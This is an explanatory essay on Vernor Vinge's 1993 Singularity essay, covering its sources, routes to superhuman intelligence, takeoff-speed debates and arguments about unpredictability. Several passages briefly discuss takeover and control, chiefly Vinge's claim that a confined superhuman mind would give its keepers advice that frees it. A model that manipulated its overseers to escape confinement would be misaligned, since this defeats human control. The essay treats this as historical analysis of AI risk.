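# Vernor Vinge's 1993 Singularity Essay: Unpredictability, Competition and the Case for Danger

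## What did the 1993 essay say, and where did its ideas come from?

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) is a short essay that Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, wrote for a NASA symposium. He opened the abstract by predicting that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after, "the human era will be ended." Vinge called this event the Singularity. He thought that nobody could foresee what would follow it, that competition would defeat any attempt to prevent it, and that it might go very badly for humans.

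Vinge was a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and a computer scientist. The quotation website Quotewise gives his dates as 2 October 1944 to 20 March 2024. He had been publishing fiction since the 1960s. A profile from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), *Vernor Vinge on future technologies, the mind, and technological unemployment*, lists *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) and *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) among his best-known novels. According to Ford's *Vernor Vinge* (2013), he won five Hugo Awards, the most prestigious prize in science fiction.

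### The symposium and the versions of the text

Vision-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland who wanted somewhere to discuss technologies too far off for an ordinary project proposal. The centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored the group's symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. The foreword of the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), lists the venue as a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, but the agency's catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), lists it as the research centre. The organisers wanted keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. They invited Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Carol Stoker, who worked on remotely operated vehicles and the exploration of Mars, and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality.

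The meeting's official purpose was to stimulate thinking about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge, who spoke on the first day, wrote that science-fiction writers had once thought galactic empires would take post-human minds to build, and that now even interplanetary empires seemed to require them. He added that he would feel more comfortable viewing the arrival of such minds from a thousand years' distance "instead of twenty".

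NASA printed the paper in the proceedings that December. A slightly changed version had meanwhile gone to *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine whose guest editor had asked Vinge for something on the subject. In his introduction, included in a repost of Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, the editor recalls that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). A shorter text that seems to be this magazine version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), makes the same argument but lacks the abstract, a sentence about laws in fiction that forbid thinking machines, and a passage on how superior minds ought to treat inferior ones. A 2013 reprint is a less reliable guide to what Vinge thought in 1993 because he mixed later remarks into the old text, such as the remark that the biological route to superhuman intelligence also depends indirectly on computer hardware.

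### Von Neumann, Good, Drexler and Vinge's own column

The earliest source the essay quotes for the idea is a remark by John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first modern computers. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported it in a posthumous tribute in 1958. In the passage Vinge quotes, Ulam recalls that they discussed how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster, which gave the appearance of an approach to "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The word and the idea of a break in history were therefore in use by the 1950s, but Vinge comments that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress and did not mention intelligence greater than human.

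That second element came from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

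Vinge agreed with Good that intelligent machines could design ever better machines, but he took no comfort from Good's proviso that the first one be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

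By 1993, Vinge had held a version of the idea for about a decade. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that it came to him at a scientific panel in 1982 (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces his account in its *Singularity* entry). He thought that if people ever produced a human-equivalent intelligence, things would very soon be very different, and in some sense unknowable, because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. Vinge calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" on his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and it contains the earliest use of the word in this sense that the dictionary records.

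The 1983 column says the coming transition would bring history to a point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison grew out of Vinge's complaint, as a writer, that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. The 1993 essay describes the same difficulty as "an opaque wall across the future", which he thought the writers of technically careful science fiction had been the first to run into. It also gives years for the arrival of the greater intelligences, which in 1983 he had said were coming "soon".

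Vinge disagreed with K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that introduced many readers to nanotechnology. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were near and threatened the human status quo, but held that people could confine them and still use their results. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

Vinge combined these ideas into something that neither von Neumann nor Good nor Drexler had quite proposed. He kept the break in history from von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, but gave it a different cause. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote. Without it, he thought, fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed. He was thinking of the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted in 1969 that progress would end in a golden age, but had allowed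 that a transhuman intelligence would upset the prediction. Vinge also kept Good's idea of runaway growth in intelligence, but thought it could start with a computer network, or with a person who had a good enough interface to a computer.

### The essay's terms

The Singularity, then, is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the break in history that it causes. Mathematicians use the word for a point at which a function stops being well behaved, as 1/*x* does at zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. Vinge borrowed the idea of a breakdown, but nothing in his Singularity becomes infinite. He describes "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has a finite value on every date.

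A superhuman intelligence is any mind that surpasses humans intellectually, whether it is a machine, a network, a person joined to computers or a biologically enhanced person. One route to it is to join people to computers and networks instead of building a separate machine mind. Vinge called this intelligence amplification (IA), and he thought people were already doing it, mostly without noticing. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get the top score on any existing written intelligence test.

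He also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster, which he illustrated with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge supposed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but it would still experience tens of thousands of years.

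Strong superhumanity means a mind that is better in kind. Vinge argued that speed alone would not produce one by asking readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expected the answer to be no, though he allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired before it was sped up. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but his best guess was that such minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows, so that parts of a self could be copied and merged, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and he thought better guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

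### The argument in five steps

Vinge's essay moves from forecast to danger to remedy, with many asides. Although he did not number his steps, the reasoning can be divided into five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Several routes lead to superhuman intelligence. Vinge lists four: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks that "wake up" together with their users; interfaces so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human intellect. That there are several is, for him, a further reason for confidence. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, and on that trend he based his thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so Vinge pinned himself down: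 he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also granted that it might never come. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would have failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

2. Progress then runs away. Once minds greater than human ones drive progress, it goes faster, and one of the things it can produce is still greater minds, in still less time. Vinge's analogy is evolutionary. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection can work, whereas humans can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would open a comparable gap above humans. He wrote of great changes within "a month or two (or a day or two)". Later writers call a transition of hours to weeks a hard takeoff, and one of years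 or longer a soft takeoff. On the symposium's closing panel the moderator asked how a being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied, in the transcript that NASA published, that it could not if "design" meant understanding the product as one understands a cabinet. Builders could instead set up the parts, experiment and keep whatever worked, and they would end up with a creature they did not understand, much as parents do.

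3. Human models fail. The Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This is the unpredictability claim: people cannot foresee what happens once superhuman intelligence exists. For the period afterwards Vinge said that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. The claim has weaker and stronger versions, and he had to answer for his concept five years later, when the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, published comments from thirteen people and Vinge's response.

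4. Nobody can call a halt, and nobody can keep the result on a leash. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", Vinge wrote, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is the inevitability claim, and its "if" matters, since Vinge had just conceded that superhuman intelligence might prove impossible. Its target is relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology. Confinement, which means keeping a superhuman system physically or informationally isolated while using its results, fails in Vinge's view because a mind that thinks fast enough would find advice to give its keepers that incidentally set it free. Rules built into the mind fail because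 any rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competitors would then favour the rivals. Krueger took a similar line on the panel. When Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that put them out of business, he answered that there was a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go".

5. The result may be very bad, and what remains open is how it begins. Asked how bad the post-human era could be, Vinge's own answer is "pretty bad". Human extinction is one possibility and, he thought, perhaps not the most frightening. Yet humans are the ones who start the process, and "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." People can therefore still set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others, although, as with avalanches, it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. Vinge had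 hoped that intelligence amplification would prove a clearly safer path. Having gone through his own list of projects he found some of them frightening too, not least because amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with millions of years of deadly competition bred into them. He was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

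## Do several routes make superhuman intelligence likely?

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware was improving steadily and there were four separate ways to get there.

Vinge developed some of the four routes more than others. For machine minds, he argued only that whoever built a human equivalent could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. He thought networks were moving fastest, and that the Internet might bring on the Singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought the computers of the day would collapse under their own complexity without the help system administrators got there.

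Vinge gave the most space to close human-computer interfaces. He judged them very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems were already solved in humans. His proposals ranged from modest ones, such as better software for group work, to surgical implants. He wrote that a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require placing a huge number of electrodes very precisely.

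The essay lists biology as a route in one line and says very little about it afterward. Its closest later discussion is a suggestion to give developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures, which is as much an interface experiment as a biological one.

### What the number of routes adds

Suppose each of the four routes has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%. Under these assumptions, superhuman intelligence is more likely than not, even though each route will probably fail. Vinge gave no probabilities, but his argument must work this way if the number of routes is a reason for confidence.

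The result depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose instead that all four need some shared condition, which has a 50% chance of holding, and that each route has a 40% chance of success if it does. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 44%. If the shared condition has only a 25% chance and each route then has an 80% chance, the chance of at least one success is just under 25%. However many routes there are, this chance cannot exceed the probability of the condition they share.

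Vinge himself wrote that the first three routes to superhuman intelligence depended largely on better hardware. Biology is therefore the only route that is fairly independent of the others, and he said the least about it.

He kept using the argument, but his routes became less independent. In a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called the breadth of projects that might lead to the Singularity one of the strongest arguments for its likelihood. He said hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were working on them, many unaware that they were part of the enterprise. He still listed four routes, but he had replaced biology with "Digital Gaia", in which networked sensors and processors become so common that the physical world starts to compute. Every route on the new list runs on computer hardware. He also noted that the routes interact, which helps each one progress but makes them even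 less independent.

Having four routes makes the forecast less vulnerable to the failure of any particular approach to AI. It offers little protection if computers stop improving, or if nobody can write software that makes use of them. The number of routes also makes a ban on superhuman intelligence harder to write.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge's range of dates, 2005 to 2030, could have come from a workshop he describes in the essay. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, brought people together to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. By Vinge's account, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the power of the human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032.

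Two minorities disagreed with the majority in opposite directions. One thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. The other suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the first gap takes about fifteen years and closing the second takes about fifty. So the dispute over neurons alone could move the date of parity from 2007 to the early 2040s.

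Vinge also expected software to take many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. That makes 2030 a rather tight upper limit, because a forecaster who accepted the majority's range and added time for software would have set a later one.

He stood by the dates in all his recorded comments on them. He called the range still "reasonable" in a 2003 comment in the essay's reprint, and repeated it in the 2010 talk. He was right that superhuman intelligence would not arrive before 2005. As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left.

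Vinge's prediction is clearer about dates than about what would fulfill it. The 1993 essay gives no test for superhuman intelligence. In later talks, Vinge described creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, a machine that outdoes people only at mathematics or programming would not qualify.

### What would have shown that it was not coming

Vinge tried to describe what it would look like if the Singularity failed to happen, and he cited two well-known arguments against thinking machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human mathematical insight does things no algorithm can do. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer could manipulate symbols well enough to pass for a Chinese speaker without understanding any Chinese. Vinge wrote that if either was right, the Singularity might never come.

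Vinge conceded more than he had to. Both arguments are about computers, so neither rules out superhuman intelligence in a person who is biologically enhanced or has a very good computer interface. Searle's argument doesn't limit what a machine can do, since the answers given in Chinese in his thought experiment are perfectly good. A machine that invented better than any engineer while understanding nothing would not be "awake" in Vinge's sense, but humans would still lose control of progress.

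His other sign, a levelling off of hardware performance in the early 2000s, was easier to check. By 2010 he could report that computing had reached the petaflop range, a million billion operations per second, and still seemed on track with Moravec's projections.

By then he was more worried that software would improve much more slowly than hardware. In his replies to the 1998 critics, Vinge imagined an essayist of 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that machines would never reach human level. He thought the most likely explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.) Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software can do, so ten doublings,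 which make the hardware about a thousand times more powerful, would add only ten times that amount.

Vinge took the law seriously as a possibility but did not claim it was true. He called his own statement of it "a bungle" because he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness. The later comments in the reprint call software complexity the strongest argument against the Singularity and say that the 1993 text missed it. Software complexity is also a good candidate for the shared condition in the probability example, since AI, networks and interfaces all need large software systems that work.

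That September, Vinge ranked the scenarios from most to least probable in a post to the Extropians mailing list. He put a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems first. His second scenario was that no Singularity happens, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines grow together into a single organism, probably through a very gentle takeoff. He called betting on such things "really foolish" and gave no percentages. Still, it is striking that he ranked failure second and did not name a separate AI project, the route most people associate with him.

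Vinge described this failure in more detail in two later talks. Vinge (2005) described a future of "Legacy Software Forever", in which programs grow more bloated and deliver less, and programmers must choose between digging through old code and rewriting what already exists. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, traced the economic consequences in a period he called the "Age of Failed Dreams". Large projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends without having hit a physical barrier.

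In the rest of the 2007 talk, Vinge considered what might follow over thousands of years. He sketched a return to nuclear standoff, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age, and urged cheap access to space so that humanity would have settlements beyond Earth.

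In this period Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome for the near future. That ranks it only among futures in which civilisation survives, so someone who holds this view can also think a catastrophe is more likely than the Singularity.

### Where the routes stand

In his 1998 replies, Vinge also named a symptom that would count against Murphy's Counterpoint. If people kept engineering large systems step by step, he would bet on stagnation. If builders of very powerful systems turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches", the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. By 2005 he was listing training and teaching among the ways people might come to program.

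That is roughly what happened. The large AI models of the 2020s are neural networks, which developers train on huge amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Nobody fully understands the resulting models. By Vinge's test, this is good evidence that software complexity has not blocked the machine route, but it does not show whether runaway progress will follow.

In late 2026, AI is well ahead of the other three routes. The Internet connects most of humanity but has not become an intelligent entity in any sense that researchers agree on, and much of its importance has come from supplying training data for AI. Brain implants let some paralysed people type or speak through a computer. Vinge expected this kind of medical use early on, but the implants are far from making their users superhuman. No biological technique has produced a person with an intellect beyond the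 ordinary human range.

Vinge's proposal for chess is relevant to the interface route because chess allows a fairly clean comparison between a machine alone and a machine with a human partner. In 1993 programs could already beat almost all humans. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit human-computer teams, hoping that competition would advance intelligence amplification as it had advanced chess programs. In the reprint, Vinge adds that the former world champion Garry Kasparov had since developed matches between computer-assisted players, called "advanced chess", but that, as far as he knew, more general tournaments did not admit such teams.

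Kasparov played the first of these matches against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. The best-known success came in 2005, when two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online "freestyle" tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their better process for working with their machines. For a while, Vinge was right that a person working with a chess program could play better than the program alone.

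The advantage did not last in any obvious form. Programs became so strong that a human partner has little to correct. Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and permits computer help. At the top level nearly every game is now a draw, which makes it hard to tell whether the human contributes anything.

Evidence from outside chess is mostly similar. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024 and found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the human was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The combinations did relatively well at creating content and badly at making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems are old, and most of the human partners had not used their system for long. But if the pattern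 holds, better AI will leave fewer tasks on which a human partner helps, which is a problem for the hope that people could reach superhuman intelligence by working with AI.

### Does progress then run away?

Even if one of the routes worked, Vinge still needed a reason to think that the first superhuman mind would quickly lead to much greater ones. Several of his 1998 critics doubted this step more than they doubted that the first such mind would arrive.

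Hanson, who had invited 34 people to comment, began with a scenario he thought some readers had in mind. An engineer redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then does it again. If every further 1% takes the same amount of thought, and a smarter engineer thinks proportionately faster, each step takes less time than the last. If the first step takes a month, infinitely many steps take a total of 101 months.

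He rejected the assumption that the task stays equally hard, since people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each step is also 1% harder than the one before, the speed-up cancels out, so every step takes a month and growth is ordinary exponential growth. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows. The outcome therefore depends on whether ability or difficulty rises faster, which cannot be settled by arguing that intelligence helps to produce intelligence.

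Hanson's examples suggested that further improvement usually gets harder as ability grows. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly with time. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century, and decades of computer aids had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's law. These examples are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they all involve human brains, which nobody could copy or rebuild. They are weaker evidence about minds that can be copied as fast as someone can supply the hardware.

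Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, had given a version of the argument that involved machines, and Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In it, human-equivalent computers take two years to double computer speeds. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete in four years. In the list discussion (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson answered that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in hardware doubling times, and that twice as many chip researchers would not halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback and did not think it plausible as it stood. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers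 already used each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced exponential growth, and he saw no reason why it should become explosive.

Hanson also argued from economics that a gain in intelligence lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which makes the economy larger once but does not by itself make it grow faster from then on. Vinge seemed to be claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson objected that progress had accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. He added that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

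In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) distinguished a slow mode of growth, in which human impatience limits investment, from a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends suggested that the economy might switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought that computers might have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to matter yet. Once they outweighed human brains thousands or millions of times over, problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson, a sceptic, granted that on those assumptions output might double about every two years, but he was not sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. This was a large concession, because an economy that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year, while a few percent is normal for the world economy.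 Growth at that rate would be a greater acceleration than the Industrial Revolution, though still far slower than a transformation in "a month or two".

Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that anything much greater would follow quickly. He argued that humanity already has many human-level minds, and its cognitive scientists have not worked out how to make smarter ones, so a machine with the same abilities would have no obvious advantage beyond speed. Even a very fast mind would have to wait for experimental results, and to change the world it would need money and the cooperation of companies and people who move at their own pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the productivity gains became apparent. He expected a "Surge", with enormous improvements over years, decades or even centuries.

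Vinge answered the question of speed by repeating his evolutionary analogy. He called a speed-up from faster simulations plausible and referred More to the same passage, adding that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Hanson complained, fairly, that this mostly rephrased the 1993 essay. The analogy gives some reason to expect faster progress, but none to expect the change within weeks rather than decades.

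Two of Vinge's remarks to other commentators are stronger answers to More. He told the novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. He told the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. If either is right, slow institutions would delay the transition much less than More supposed. But Vinge offered both as intuitions, and his critics had no worked-out case to test them against.

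Vinge had written that his concept came down to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible within years, and it would bring forms of progress less understandable than those of the past. Neither point covers how fast the change would be. By the middle of September, Hanson had given up on getting an answer and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing which he was "not willing to elaborate on or defend".

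Vinge added an example ten years later, in an essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo excerpted. He based the possibility of a hard takeoff partly on fast-spreading malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which crossed the Internet within minutes in 2003. Slammer is good evidence that a finished program can spread faster than institutions can react, which weakens More's point about slow organisations. But the worm did not improve itself as it spread, so it does not answer Hanson's objection, which was about how long improvements take to find.

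## Does greater intelligence make the future unpredictable?

Vinge thought that people could not foresee what would happen once superhuman minds existed. This unpredictability gave the Singularity its name. In 1998, his critics attacked this claim more often than any other. Vinge found that interesting because, in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

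### Three versions of the claim

Someone who calls the future after the Singularity unpredictable may mean any of three things:

- The modest version: forecasts about that period will be less reliable than forecasts usually are.
- The action version: nobody can predict the particular choices of a mind much smarter than their own.
- The total version: nobody can know anything about how things will turn out.

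Anyone who accepts the total version must also accept the other two, but not the reverse. For example, a taxi passenger who doesn't know which streets the driver will take can still be nearly certain of reaching the station.

Vinge's wording moved between these versions. In 1993 he wrote of "an opaque wall across the future" and of a point where "our models must be discarded", and both phrases suggest the total version. But he also wrote that the event might be "a great surprise and a greater unknown", which also fits the modest version.

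The phrase about models is weaker than it sounds, because when one model fails another may work. Vinge explained his metaphor this way in 1998, writing that a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". Sandberg (2013) makes a similar point about physics in *Models of Technological Singularity*. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain mathematical singularities, which merely show where the theories stop applying. Similarly, if a model of economic growth reaches infinity in 2030, its author should conclude that it leaves out some factor that will matter before then.

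Vinge was less guarded in a 1995 interview with *Wired*. He said the event is called a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". It is hard to read this as anything other than a claim that nothing after the singularity can be known in advance.

A year later, in a short piece for a British science fiction convention (attached to his 1998 replies), Vinge described what lay beyond that point. He introduced the piece as one "possible flavor of unknowability", followed by "[sic]" and a smiley. He wrote that the post-human era was in one sense beyond human knowing, because its major players would be like gods compared to people. He then imagined a worldwide system of billions of computing nodes, many of them superhuman. The nodes would compete mostly by sharing what they knew, so the losers would continue to take part. Very large minds would form to work on a hard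 problem and then break up into smaller ones.

By 1998 Vinge had settled on more careful language, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that what comes after the transition is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Both statements describe the future as less knowable rather than unknowable, so they express the modest version of the claim, although "qualitatively" and "intrinsically" suggest that he still thought the difference was large.

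Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, gives a good argument for the modest version. For the last hundred thousand years, humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet, and human brains have produced all social and technological progress. Every past case that a forecaster can learn from therefore involves human minds. People who tried to foresee the effects of the railway did badly, but they could assume that passengers would want roughly what people had always wanted. If minds of a different kind start to make the decisions, forecasters can no longer rely on that assumption.

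It is hard to say how much accuracy forecasters would lose, because their forecasts were not very accurate to begin with. Sandberg found few models of how predictable the future will be, which did not surprise him, since human experts are usually weak at long-term forecasting even without a singularity. The modest version of the unpredictability claim implies that a forecast for 2060, which would be poor in any case, will be worse.

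Yudkowsky called the view he attributed to Vinge the "Event Horizon" school and separated its core claim from its strong claim. The core claim is that smarter minds will make the future different in kind and much stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after their arrival is "absolutely unpredictable". He divided two other schools in the same way. One holds that technological change accelerates along smooth curves, and its strong claim is that people can use those curves to predict when new technologies will arrive. The other is Good's intelligence explosion, and its strong claim is that intelligence will surge upwards until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict.

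Vinge's essay contains one of these conflicts. He wrote that once superhuman minds were in charge of progress, it would run away, perhaps within a month or two. This is a bold prediction about what happens after the Singularity, but if people can know nothing about that period, they cannot know that progress will be fast.

### Why a smarter mind's choices are hard to predict

The best argument for unpredictability supports the version about a superintelligence's actions. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be one yourself, and you are not. This argument appears in the entry on the event horizon thesis at LessWrong, a website for discussion of rationality and AI.

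Suppose a club chess player could predict which move Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would choose in any position. The player could then play those moves against anyone and win as often as Deep Blue does. Since club players do not win that often, none of them can predict its move in every position. The same reasoning applies to any task on which one mind reliably outperforms another.

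The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than it may first appear.

Greater intelligence rules out predicting *every* choice a superior mind makes, but some choices remain predictable. A beginner can often guess a grandmaster's next move, for example when only one move avoids losing the queen. In a simple enough game, a person can predict all of a superior mind's good options. An adult who has worked out noughts and crosses can list every move that avoids defeat, and a more intelligent player could not add to the list.

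The argument also concerns whether people could predict a superhuman mind's choices in time for the prediction to be useful. If the mind is superhuman only in its speed, a patient person could in principle work through the same thoughts and reach the same choice, but long after the mind had made it. Only a mind better in kind might make choices that no ordinary person could reach, however long they took.

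People can also understand things they could not have predicted. Many chess players can follow an explanation of why a brilliant move wins even though they could never have found it, and a mathematician can check a proof that they would never have discovered. So people might be constantly surprised by superhuman minds and still understand much of what had happened once someone explained it honestly.

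The argument shows that a weaker mind cannot foresee all of a stronger mind's choices. Its most important gap is that the weaker mind might still be able to foresee the results of those choices.

### The chess example

Chess players have ratings under a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score for a game between them. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is

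1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

The stronger player's expected score per game is about 0.76 for a rating difference of 200 points and about 0.91 for 400 points. For 800 points it is 1 / 1.01, or about 0.99, so over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about ninety-nine points, for instance by winning ninety-eight and drawing two.

Suppose a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time, which would be quite good for a weak player. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting every move right in a forty-move game is one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Yet the same spectator can predict the winner correctly almost every time.

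Yudkowsky developed this contrast in two blog posts of October 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what a poor chess player can mean by saying that Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. The poor player would guess the same next move for either man, because they can only look for the best move they can find themselves. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't change which move they expect on any particular turn, but it does make them expect the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won.

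This also separates intelligence from randomness, which can be just as hard to predict from one moment to the next. The spectator's guesses are well calibrated if moves they consider 30% likely happen 30% of the time. In that case, a device that picked moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities would be just as surprising on each move as the stronger player, but it would play badly and lose to a strong opponent. The spectator could tell only from the result that the stronger player was choosing well.

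Yudkowsky later named this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty" in honour of Vinge. As an agent becomes more intelligent, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Only the claim about actions agrees with what Vinge said in 1995. If the claim about outcomes is right, greater intelligence makes some facts about the future easier to predict.

How far does this carry over from chess to superhuman minds? A spectator at a chess game has several advantages.

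In chess, the rules fix what both players are trying to do. LessWrong's entry says that if people can predict a superintelligence's goals, they can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if they don't know how. If they can't predict its goals, the chess example doesn't help. People later argued about whether anyone could know such an AI's goals in advance, but Vinge hardly discussed the question in 1993.

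The spectator also knows how strong the players are, because both have played many rated games. Before the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, most professional players expected Lee to win easily, and so did Lee. AlphaGo won four games to one. In the second game it played a move that commentators first took for a mistake. DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, reported that the program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play that move. The professionals failed to predict the move, as the action version implies they would, but they also failed to predict the result because they had underestimated the program.

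Finally, predicting who will win a chess game is a special case, because winning is what the players are trying to do. A spectator who is sure that White will win still can't tell whether the pawn in front of White's king will survive, because White will keep it or give it up as the position requires. People who wonder what superhuman minds would do to the world mostly want to know what would happen to humans. If those minds are aiming at something else, people may learn little about their own fate from knowing that the minds will succeed.

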